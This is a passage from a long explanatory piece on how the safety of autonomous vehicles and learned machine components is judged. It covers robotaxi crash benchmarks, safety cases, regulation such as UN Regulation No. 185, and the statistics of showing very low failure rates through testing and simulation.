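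Analysts have also objected that robotaxis drive in easy conditions, only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The benchmark largely accounts for this because it covers human drivers on the same kinds of street and gives extra weight to busy districts. It can't correct for the time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour. People crash more often late at night, so the benchmark is too lenient if robotaxis drive mostly by day and too strict if they drive mostly at night. None of the cities gets much snow. A good record in Phoenix therefore doesn't justify approving the same car for motorways or for winter in Minneapolis.

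Empty cars further complicate the injury figures. A robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Jang found that about half of the crashes in driverless operation involved an empty vehicle, and that this explained about 42 per cent of the difference in how often a crash injured someone. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell as much as crashes with injuries. Its injury counts also include people outside the car.

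Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. Having fewer people in cars does reduce the number hurt per mile driven, but a passenger might prefer to know the risk per mile travelled with someone on board. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, which is only a guess, its 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would become 1.34 per million miles with a passenger, still 64 per cent below the human figure.

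### Other operators and other machines

Everything so far concerns one company, Waymo. US rules require operators to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS says that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. The study counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Amazon's Zoox, but whether 10 crashes is a good record depends on the distance driven. Jang tried to avoid this problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes while turning across oncoming traffic each made up a smaller share of automated cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. But a company's cars could have that mix and still crash ten times as often as human drivers do. Waymo also accounts for 79 per cent of the driverless crashes in the pooled data, even under the broader of two definitions.

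Driving systems differ widely in safety where researchers have been able to compare them. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used early data from San Francisco and found that Cruise's robotaxis, which General Motors has since abandoned, crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested the open-source system Autoware in simulation and on a closed track in Michigan (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, 2026). Autoware showed 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average driver. The test was designed to find weaknesses, so it doesn't represent ordinary traffic, but Autoware can't be assumed safe just because Waymo is.

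Tesla's published figures are for a different kind of system, "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which requires the driver to watch the road and step in when needed. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) cites about 1.5 million miles per minor collision, against 0.23 million for the benchmark. This measures the software and an attentive human together. If the driver prevents nine out of ten of the software's mistakes, the software alone would do far worse. The paper also notes that companies usually compare themselves with average driving instead of with similar cars or similar drivers. According to the insurance figures above, average driving is a noticeably easier standard to beat.

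Even Waymo's record doesn't fully apply to its own next release. The 271 million miles combine many versions of its software and several generations of hardware, and a retrained network can get worse at something it used to do well. If the fleet drives 5 million miles a week, it would have three or four injury crashes a week at the present rate, so a doubling would show within a month or two. Serious ones would happen about every 18 weeks, so an update that doubled that rate could stay in use for a year before anyone was sure. Waymo agrees that past crash rates can't establish whether a new release is safe enough, and relies on a safety case for that.

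Outside road traffic, it is often unclear what the machine replaces. A learned controller for a robot arm might replace a fenced robot that could barely hurt anyone, or a person lifting heavy boxes, and the same controller could fail the first comparison and pass the second. Repeated comparisons can also let standards slip over time. US regulators clear most medical devices on evidence that they are as safe and effective as a device already on sale, which may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older one. If each new device is allowed to be slightly worse, within the margin of error, then after many generations the latest can be much worse than the first, even though every device passed.

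The same problem will arise on the roads once robotaxis are common. A rival to Waymo that was 30 per cent safer than the average driver would have about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles and would easily pass positive risk balance. But if it took Waymo's passengers by charging lower fares, each mile it took over would carry four times the risk of injury. The rule "globally at least as good" would reject the rival, because Waymo's cars would be the system already in use. Positive risk balance would reject it only if regulators updated the benchmark as the traffic changed.

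New journeys also count, because cheap robotaxis will attract people who would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home. At its present injury rate, a robotaxi fleet can drive 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile it removes before injury crashes start to rise. That margin is generous, but a robotaxi trip that replaces a bus ride removes no car journey, so it adds a small risk however good the driving. Waymo argues that total mileage would have to grow by over 80 per cent before crashes increased, which it considers unrealistic. This is the wrong calculation, because whether crashes increase depends on how many human-driven miles the robotaxis replace.

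## Fourth view: require a reasoned case, because no single number is enough

In the fourth view, a developer may release a machine only after explaining, in a form others can check, why it is safe enough for a stated use. Injury rates and failure probabilities are part of the evidence, but none of them is enough on its own.

Probabilities for new software hazards are often guesses, and a risk calculation can't be more accurate than its least accurate factor. Engineers may know to within 10 per cent how often people step into the road. But if they can only guess to within a factor of 100 how often a new network fails to detect a person in a carnival costume, their estimated injury rate for that hazard could be wrong by a factor of 100. Werling and colleagues left programming errors out of BMW's total. Somebody still has to judge, from how the team built and checked the software, whether the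 precautions against such errors are good enough.

A good average also doesn't excuse a reckless act. In the first months of the 2025–26 school year, the Austin, Texas, school district reported that Waymo's robotaxis had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times. They hit nobody, so none of these incidents appears in the company's crash record. Even if a robotaxi had killed a child in one of them, Waymo's rate of serious crashes up to June 2026 would still have been more than 90 per cent below the human benchmark. Waymo still recalled the software in December 2025.

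A limit can also make engineers stop reducing risk too early. Suppose a fleet causes ten serious injuries a year when its limit allows twenty, and an engineer finds a software change that would prevent two of the ten at almost no cost. The company already meets the limit without the change, but a duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable would require it, because that duty still applies below the limit.

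### Duty of care

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, have developed this view for self-driving cars. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) calls "safer than a human driver" a superficial measure. Comparable human drivers are hard to find, and a fleet could lower total harm while shifting some of it onto other people.

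Their alternative starts from negligence law. A driver owes other road users a duty of care, and a court asks whether the driver took reasonable care on that occasion. A driver who runs a red light can't use thirty years without an accident as a defence. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), Widen and Koopman propose holding a "computer driver" to the same duty and making the manufacturer liable for any breach. An injured pedestrian would then have to show that a careful person would have stopped, but wouldn't need experts to find the defect in a neural network.

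Such a duty could make a company pay for strange mistakes even if its cars make far fewer mistakes than people do. But paying compensation doesn't take the cars off the road, and a company whose cars injure fewer people has fewer claims to pay.

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and Widen say that existing standards concentrate on risk from identified hazards and still assume that a human supervises the vehicle. They instead define a system as safe if it meets all its safety constraints, which can limit risk or anything else that matters to the people affected. One constraint might be an injury rate below that of human drivers, and another might be never to pass a stopped school bus. A car has to meet both, so an excellent injury rate can't make up for passing the bus. The definition leaves open what to do when constraints conflict, for example when a car can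 avoid a cyclist only by crossing a solid line.

### Accidents in which no part fails

Nancy Leveson of MIT objects to how engineers calculate accident probabilities. They usually list the ways parts can fail, estimate how often each failure happens, and combine the results. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that many accidents happen even though every part works as specified. One of her standard examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that the landing legs probably jolted as they unfolded, and that the software registered the jolt as touchdown and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The sensors and software both worked as designed, so a table of failure rates would not have included this accident.

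Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. An accident happens when the people, software and organisations in charge of a process fail to enforce a constraint on it. Her method for finding such cases, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps:

1. Engineers list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back.
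3. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to omit it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon.
4. They work out how each dangerous command could come about.

A remote operator's command to "drive on" is dangerous if someone is standing in front of the delivery robot. The operator might give that command because the video arrives two seconds late, even though the camera, the network and the operator are all working normally.

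STPA finds hazards that a risk budget would miss, but it doesn't rank them. A team that can fix only one of the video delay and the pedestrian detector has to estimate which will hurt more people. Teams also can't fully enforce the constraint "always detect pedestrians" with a learned detector, so they have to ask how often the detector can be allowed to fail. Leveson's critique is a good reason to distrust a total that contains only component failures, but measured failure rates are still useful.

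### How engineers build a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It consists of claims (such as "the robot stops within 1.2 m"), evidence (such as brake tests), and reasons why the evidence supports the claims and the claims together support the conclusion. A good case also records doubts, which specialists call defeaters.

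HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) recommends safety cases for approving low-speed automated vehicles in Britain. The vehicle engineering company advised against fixed rules because the technology was changing quickly and there was no standard method for showing it was safe. Its proposed report to the regulator would describe the vehicles and their use, the safety analysis, the tests and the safety management system (a company's arrangements for finding and fixing safety problems). The report would also include an argument for why all this is enough.

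Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, lists the topics such a case must cover. Koopman led the drafting of the standard, which sets no pass mark for how well the machine must drive and leaves the developer to justify one.

The University of York's AMLAS method (2021) sets out the argument needed when a component is learned. Engineers start from the hazards of the whole machine and derive requirements for the model, such as the distance at which it must detect a person. They then argue in turn that the training data fit those requirements, that the training was sound, that the model passes tests on separate data, and that it still works inside the machine. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Ibrahim Habli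 and colleagues at York, places this argument within a larger one. The larger argument is "balanced" because it covers concerns such as privacy and fairness alongside safety, "integrated" because it links the social and ethical reasoning to the technical evidence, and "grounded" because it follows established safety practice. A detector could pass every test and still fail the larger argument if, for example, it worked noticeably worse for wheelchair users.

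Engineers also need to start the argument early. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, report that car makers often assemble it only after development is over. Teams that do this tend to build the argument around the evidence they already have. Loba and colleagues want engineers to draft the argument along with the first design and revise both together, so that they change the machine when they can't support a claim.

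### A small case for a delivery robot

Suppose a company wants to run a delivery robot on the pavements of a town centre at up to 6 km/h. The company's main claim is that the robot doesn't strike pedestrians. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) likewise suggests a top-level claim about avoiding harm to people, and introduces the concept of risk only later, when product standards require it. No detector can guarantee that the robot will never strike a pedestrian, so the claims supporting the main one need numbers. The details in this table are invented.

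| Supporting claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The robot overlooks at most 1 in 10,000 people in its path | Two misses in 70,000 recorded encounters | The recordings show few crouching children and no snow |
| Once it detects someone, it stops within 1.2 m | 500 braking tests with a full load, on dry and wet paving | Nobody tested it on wet leaves |
| If it touches someone, the bumper cuts the motors before it causes a serious injury | Collision tests with a dummy | A frail person might fall even after a light push |
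| It runs only in the conditions of the tests | Staff recall the robots when the forecast shows frost | Forecasts miss patches of ice |

The argument might be that the robot can strike someone only if it fails to detect them, takes too long to stop, or runs in conditions where the tests don't apply. The first, second and fourth claims would show that each of these is rare, and the third that the harm is limited if one happens anyway.

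A reviewer could find a flaw in this argument without disputing any of the evidence. If someone steps out of a doorway 90 cm in front of the robot, the robot detects them at once and brakes as promised, but it needs 1.2 m to stop. With a reaction time of 0.3 s and braking at 2 m/s², it hits them at 3.9 km/h. A reviewer could not find this problem from the detector's failure rate, because the detector worked correctly. The robot would have stopped in time at 5 km/h or less, so the company could add a claim that it slows to that speed beside doorways, and then program it to do so.

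### Checking the argument in service

UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that test whether claims in the safety case still hold in service. They differ from ordinary performance figures, such as deliveries per day, because crossing a threshold means that part of the safety case is wrong, even if nobody has been harmed.

Staff could check the delivery robot's first claim by going through a sample of its recordings and counting the people it overlooked. If the claim is true, they should find no more than about two in 20,000 encounters. If they find six, the claim is probably false, since a true claim would lead to six or more less than 2 per cent of the time. The company should then slow the robots down or withdraw them until it knows the cause, which might be that more small children are about during the school holidays.

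Good indicators for rarer events are hard to find. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises European Commission tests on a US collection of driving recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. In separating crashes from normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.883 means that, given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance can be used to pick out the crash about 88 times in 100. That could help to reveal a trend across a fleet, but if the distance were used as an alarm for single events, most of the alarms would be false because normal driving is far more common than crashing.

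### The National Academies study and Waymo's release criteria

The National Academies committee's 2025 conclusions mostly favour the fourth view. The committee found that general performance figures are usually not enough to evaluate safety, because training aims at a low average error and can make a model worse in rare situations to improve it in common ones. A model can also be right for the wrong reason. The committee describes one that told bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background, and an accuracy score on similar pictures would not reveal this. The committee wants engineers to divide the operating conditions into scenarios, set a separate accuracy target for each, and have an independent team collect the test data.

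Some of the necessary assumptions can't be checked before release. For example, engineers test whether a network detects unfamiliar objects by showing it objects held back from training, and they have to assume that these resemble the unfamiliar objects it will encounter on the road. The National Academies committee therefore wants developers to keep collecting new cases and retraining. It also calls for an independent body to analyse incidents, including near misses, and for compulsory upgrades that remove known causes. The committee still uses a numerical benchmark, 10⁻⁹. Its findings describe the state of knowledge at the end of 2024.

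Waymo also says it combines numbers with judgement. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Francesca Favarò and colleagues at Waymo, describes about a dozen criteria for approving a new software release, including cybersecurity, collision avoidance in tests, predicted collision risk and compliance with traffic rules. Senior staff review the results and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A low predicted collision risk isn't enough to approve a release that breaks traffic rules. Waymo hasn't published the thresholds, so outsiders can judge its choice of criteria but not how strict they are. The software that drove past school buses in Austin went through Waymo's release process, so including the right criterion doesn't guarantee that the tests for it are thorough.

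### UN Regulation No. 185

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two matching sets of rules for automated driving, according to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as the EU states, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for countries including the United States, China and Canada, which each decide whether to put it into national law.

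The UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation (GTR) on automated driving systems both rest on the safety case. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer must show with claims, arguments and evidence that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An authority or a designated assessor reviews the case. The manufacturer must also have an audited safety management system, monitor its vehicles after launch and report significant safety events. According to Mondaq, the rules prohibit self-modifying AI. That suits a safety case, which can only describe software that stays the same until the manufacturer changes it.

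The draft rules contain almost no performance figures. The manufacturer has to say what level of risk would be unreasonable, and its safety case has to show that residual risk stays below that level. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis, quotes a requirement that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision". Taken literally, that is a zero-risk standard, but the safety case allows some residual risk.

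The rules also don't fix how good a "competent and careful" driver is. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that treats this driver as a general point of comparison. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, and no approach would count as better than another. One approach uses a reference driver. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, describes a driver who takes 0.4 s to perceive a risk and another 0.75 s to start braking, then slows down at up to 7.6 m/s². At 60 km/h this driver needs about 37 m to stop, or slightly more because brakes take time to reach full force. A machine that hit an obstacle appearing 30 m ahead would therefore have done no worse than the reference driver. The other approach describes how a careful driver behaves, for example by slowing down beside parked cars, as Britain's draft principles do. Two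 manufacturers could choose different approaches and meet standards that are hard to compare.

The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to governments on 30 July, and it takes effect six months later, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object before then. This procedure takes longer than the month or so that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June.

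Regulators are still working out how to apply No. 185. Britain pointed out in a September 2026 paper that some of the requirements have no matching provision for assessing them. The guidance document is on the World Forum's agenda for November. US law is a different obstacle, because federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, and a safety case is not. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt the text as binding law. The US regulator, NHTSA, is instead preparing voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases.

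### The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation

The EU's AI Act also requires a judgement that risk is acceptable without setting a numerical limit. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk AI system must reduce risks as far as technically feasible, until it can judge the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, to be "acceptable". The provider must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds, which it chooses itself and defines in advance.

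The high-risk duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses listed in the Act, such as safety components in road traffic management, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Article 9 largely doesn't apply to cars and aircraft because they have their own approval laws.

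The Machinery Regulation requires more than an independent assessment of self-evolving safety components. From 20 January 2027, the manufacturer must consider hazards that could arise as a component's behaviour evolves, and keep the machine within its defined task and space. The machine must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year. The manufacturer must also warn users about residual risks, but again the regulation sets no numerical limit. Its wording leaves open to dispute whether a network trained once and then frozen counts as "self-evolving". If it doesn't, many learned safety functions could avoid the independent assessment.

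### When the case only justifies a decision already made

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for more than 30 years. They missed the hazard that probably caused the fire, which was fuel reaching a very hot pipe. When BAE handed the case over, more than 40 per cent of the hazards were still open and another 30 per cent were unclassified.

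Leveson rejects simple risk figures and distrusts safety cases for a related reason. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, so she would ask them to show that it is unsafe instead. The pressure to find evidence of safety is greater in a company that has already announced a launch date.

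One safeguard is an independent assessor. The Nimrod's assessor, the defence company QinetiQ, supported the sign-off without properly checking the work. An assessor therefore needs the time to read the case and the power to reject it. Regulation No. 185 gives an approval authority that power. However, a manufacturer can choose which country to apply in, and the other countries that apply the regulation must recognise the approval, so a lenient authority could attract business.

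Supporters of safety cases also want the counter-arguments written into the case. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose that engineers search for reasons a claim might be false and record each one in the case with their response. Later readers can then see which doubts the team considered and which it accepted without resolving. This makes it harder to hide an unresolved hazard, though a team that believes its machine is safe may still not search very hard.

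Numerical thresholds inside the case help with that, as long as the team sets them before seeing the results. If the delivery robot's case requires the service to stop after six misses in 20,000 encounters, a manager who wants to carry on has to change a written number and give a reason. Levy and Perl propose that a regulator set the failure probability, which would prevent the company from changing it. A safety case can include such a limit as one of its claims and also require the company to stop its robots from driving into people who step out of doorways.

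## Whether a very low failure rate can be shown

The delivery robot in the last example is allowed to overlook at most 1 person in 10,000, and its makers supported their claim that it meets this limit with a test that found two misses in 70,000 encounters. The car in the earlier risk budget is allowed to fail in at most 1 encounter in 250,000. People who trust numerical limits think engineers can show that a machine meets such figures. Their critics think the most important limits are too low for any feasible test to confirm, so a company can state such a limit but never show that its machine meets it.

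### The rule of three

If a detector misses a fraction *p* of pedestrians, and each encounter is independent of the others, the probability of *n* encounters without a miss is

*(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)*

The probability of no misses in *n* encounters falls to 5 per cent when *pn* is about 3, where *p* is the detector's miss rate. A detector with a miss rate above 3/*n* would have less than a 5 per cent chance of such a record, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95 per cent upper bound. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a miss rate is below *p*, engineers need about 3/*p* encounters without a miss.

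To show that it meets its limit, the car that may fail in 4 × 10⁻⁶ of its encounters must complete 750,000 encounters without a failure. At one encounter per 100 hours, the test takes 75 million hours, or 86 years for 100 cars driving continuously. The slower car, which may fail in 4 × 10⁻⁵ of its encounters, needs a tenth as much testing.

The 3 in the rule comes from choosing 95 per cent confidence. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 uses 67 per cent in its example, which requires 1.1/*p*. A developer who wants 99 per cent confidence needs 4.6/*p*, about four times as much driving as at 67 per cent.

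Engineers can also plan a test that tolerates failures. They need 4.7/*p* encounters if they allow one miss and 6.3/*p* if they allow two. The robot's two misses in 70,000 encounters then give an upper bound of 9 in 100,000, which barely supports the claim. But the team has to choose how many misses to allow before the test starts. If it plans for none, sees one, and then extends the test to 4.7/*p* encounters, a detector exactly at the limit passes 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

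Good detectors often fail the zero-miss test too. A detector with half the maximum allowed miss rate has a 78 per cent chance of at least one miss during the test. To pass 19 times out of 20, its miss rate has to be almost 60 times lower than the limit.

The rule also assumes that encounters are independent and typical of real use. Thirty children crossing the road together in the same yellow vests are closer to one encounter than to thirty.

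### The classic limits

In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA applied this kind of arithmetic to aircraft software. Showing that a system meets a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour requires three billion hours without a failure, which would take 34 years with 10,000 copies running continuously. The same year, London software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. Someone who has watched a system run for *T* hours without a failure, and knows nothing else about it, should give it only an even chance of running for another *T* hours without one.

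Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse than American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Waymo's driverless cars had driven almost that distance by June 2026, so it no longer looks impossible. But they used many software versions over those miles, and a single death raises the requirement to 435 million miles. Aviation's figure is as far out of reach as it was in 1993.

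Engineers have since looked for ways to show a very low failure rate with less driving. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten approaches and concluded that none can fully replace road tests. Most replace some of the driving with an assumption, so they are only as good as the evidence for it.

The simplest approach is to stage the encounters instead of waiting for them. Werling and colleagues describe re-enacting a rare scenario 1,000 times on a test track, with speeds and positions drawn from fleet data. Ten tracks running around the clock, each staging one encounter every five minutes, could reach 750,000 in about nine months. This assumes that a dummy on a clean track is as hard to detect as a person on a street. A few dozen dummies can't represent the variety of clothing, posture and background in 75 million hours of driving.

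### Redundancy and shared causes

Redundancy promises a much larger saving. The three sensors from the earlier example, which missed 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters, are a camera, a lidar and a radar. Werling and colleagues have the car brake if at least two of them detect a pedestrian, so the vote fails if two or more miss the same person. If the sensors fail independently, their estimated miss rates of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002 give a probability of

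*p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵*

Engineers who tested the system only as a whole would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, compared with about 1,000 when the sensors are tested separately.

The estimate is less secure than it looks because the formula multiplies miss rates together, which compounds any errors in them. Using the 95 per cent upper bound for each sensor instead of the best estimate gives 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, almost six times higher. A later example in the same paper prints the three miss rates as 1, 2 and 3 in 10,000. These are ten times too low, and putting them into the formula would give a result 100 times too low.

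The bigger problem is common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. If slush thrown up by a truck blinds all three sensors in 1 encounter out of 10,000, the vote fails in about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ of encounters. That is about ten times as often as it would without the slush, which accounts for nine-tenths of the failures. A test of 1,000 encounters has a 90 per cent chance of never including such a failure. To show that shared causes blind all the sensors less than once in 100,000 encounters, engineers need to run the sensors together for 300,000 encounters without such a failure. Redundancy was supposed to make tests of this kind unnecessary. Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that nobody could confirm by experiment that failures are independent when failure rates are very low.

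A shared cause can make sensors fail together even when all of them are working. Werling and colleagues point out that radar and lidar software both have trouble separating a stationary object from its background, so both are more likely to miss the same stopped car. The researchers therefore estimate each sensor's performance separately for each scenario. Suppose each sensor misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 in normal weather and 1 in 10 in heavy rain, and that 1 encounter in 100 happens in heavy rain. Each sensor then misses about 2 in 1,000 overall, and the formula gives a failure rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. Calculating the rate separately for each kind of weather and then combining the results gives 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, more than twenty times higher. However, engineers can only separate conditions they have thought of.

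Experiments on learned perception give good reason to doubt that different networks fail independently. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Robert Geirhos and colleagues compared image-recognition networks picture by picture and found that networks with quite different designs made mistakes on the same pictures much more often than chance would explain. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found something similar in 1986 with 27 programs written independently to the same specification.

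Three networks that process the same camera image are therefore not independent safeguards. A camera, a radar and a lidar should do better because they measure different things, but there is little public data on how often they miss the same person. Werling and colleagues describe the shared causes of failure mainly through examples, and note that failures are so rare that their dependence on each other is hard to estimate.

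### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something about a car before they test it on the road. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge in a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, which is then updated with the test results.

The result can depend heavily on the prior when the test contains few failures or none. Statisticians use several standard priors to represent a lack of earlier knowledge. With a flat prior, the zero-miss test again requires 3/*p* encounters, but with Jeffreys' prior it requires only 1.9/*p*. A developer could thus cut the pedestrian test from 750,000 encounters to 480,000 by choosing a different prior, without learning anything new about the car. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to turn earlier knowledge into a better one.

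Conservative Bayesian inference does not require a complete prior. The assessor states only part of her prior belief, for example that she is 90 per cent sure the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, so she finds the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test and claims no more than that. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to self-driving cars.

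For a test without failures, the worst prior has only two possible failure rates. It gives probability θ, the assessor's prior confidence, to a rate of exactly ε, and the remaining probability to a rate just above the limit *p*. After *n* clean encounters, her confidence that the system meets the limit is at least

*θ·e^(−εn) / [θ·e^(−εn) + (1 − θ)·e^(−pn)]*

For the pedestrian limit of 4 × 10⁻⁶ and an engineering goal ten times stricter, she needs this many clean encounters to reach 95 per cent confidence:

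| Prior confidence that the detector meets the goal | Clean encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 818,000 |
| 80% | 433,000 |
| 90% | 208,000 |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts out 50 per cent confident that the detector is good needs more encounters than the rule of three requires. The comparison is loose, because the rule of three limits how often a bad detector would pass the test, while the Bayesian figure is the probability that this particular detector is good. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also notes that the Bayesian method can make testing feasible for someone who already has high confidence in the vehicle.

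The amount of testing required depends heavily on that prior confidence. In the bottom row, an assessor who starts at 95 per cent doesn't have to test at all. Zhao and colleagues suggest two sources for this confidence. One is a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods if it has no learned parts. The other is how often similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be as good as people thought. Neither source gives much support to a claim that a new pedestrian detector misses fewer than 1 person in 2.5 million. The method is therefore more useful for a car with a verified safety layer than for a neural network alone.

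A single failure greatly increases the amount of testing this method requires. To account for failures, Zhao and colleagues also require a floor, the lowest failure rate that current technology could achieve. If that is one miss in 250 million encounters, a single miss raises the requirement in the 90 per cent row from 208,000 encounters to 1.9 million, which is more than the 1.2 million required by the ordinary test that allows one miss. After a miss, the worst prior is one under which a detector that meets the goal would be almost perfect, so the miss is strong evidence that this detector doesn't meet it.

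The formula still assumes independent encounters. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops that assumption and finds that a record with some failures can eventually justify more confidence than one without failures. This makes sense if the assessor suspects that the tests resemble each other, because a failure-free record could mean that the car has passed the same easy test thousands of times, while scattered failures suggest that the tests varied. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate a worst case for a more practical quantity, the probability that the software will run without failure from now on.

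### Accelerated testing in simulation

Simulating ordinary traffic doesn't solve the problem of rare events, because most simulated miles are as uneventful as most miles on a road. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Shuo Feng and colleagues trained simulated drivers to act dangerously at the moments when it mattered most, and reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

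Importance sampling lets a simulator make dangerous events more common without biasing the estimated crash rate. Suppose another driver cuts in recklessly on 1 lap in 10,000 in real traffic, and the simulator makes it happen on 1 lap in 10. The cut-ins are then a thousand times too common, so each crash that follows one is counted as a thousandth of a crash. If the car crashes in 5 of 100 cut-ins over 1,000 laps, the estimate is 0.005 crashes per 1,000 laps, or one in 200,000 laps. Without the extra cut-ins, the car would have to drive about 200,000 simulated laps to have one such crash.

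Several of the same researchers developed this into a two-test assessment that an outside body could run without access to a car's software. Liu and colleagues describe the design in the first part of their Michigan assessment and report results in the second, published in October 2026.

The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving exam. For each of 14 skills, the researchers used recordings of human driving to set up cases of varying difficulty. For example, they took 11,701 recorded cut-ins and graded the possible cases by how hard the car would have to brake. They ran each case three times, and the car failed the skill if it collided even once. If there were no collisions, they calculated a confidence level by assuming that a car that passes one case would also pass similar ones. Betschinske and colleagues cite research showing that this kind of assumption doesn't hold in general.

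The Driving Intelligence Test measures a car's crash rate as it drives laps of a simulated town with junctions and roundabouts. At every step, the simulator identifies the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes it more likely to do something dangerous, while the others drive normally. Importance weights then convert the measured crash rate into a rate for ordinary traffic.

Liu and colleagues ran both tests on Autoware, and the crash rate reported earlier comes from about 3,500 laps. In the competency test, Autoware hit nobody at marked crossings, but it hit the pedestrian in 79 per cent of runs in which someone crossed elsewhere. During the laps, the researchers also found a fault they had not been looking for. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular angle, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers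 reported it.

These results show that the method can find faults, but a crash every 330 miles is easy to measure even without accelerated testing. A system that crashes less often than people do would be a harder test. The team also tried two skills on a real Tesla, which passed all ten cases. They rightly call this a demonstration, since ten trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26 per cent.

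A more basic gap is that the researchers fed Autoware the true positions of all vehicles and pedestrians, so its perception software took no part in the measured crash rate. The 79 per cent is the failure rate of a system that was given the pedestrian's position, and the assessment does not yet measure how often a learned detector misses someone. The method of acceleration may also be less effective for such misses. The simulator identifies dangerous manoeuvres by using a model of human driving as a stand-in for the car. If a detector fails on a scene that any human would find easy, nothing in this method would make that scene more common.

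Another way to speed up testing is to measure near misses and extrapolate to crashes. Betschinske and colleagues call this promising because studies have used it to match real crash statistics with much less driving. But the result depends strongly on how researchers measure closeness, and the extrapolation assumes that crashes are extreme versions of ordinary near misses. A car that always brakes in good time for the people it detects may have few near misses but drive at full speed into someone it fails to detect.

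### What makes a simulator credible

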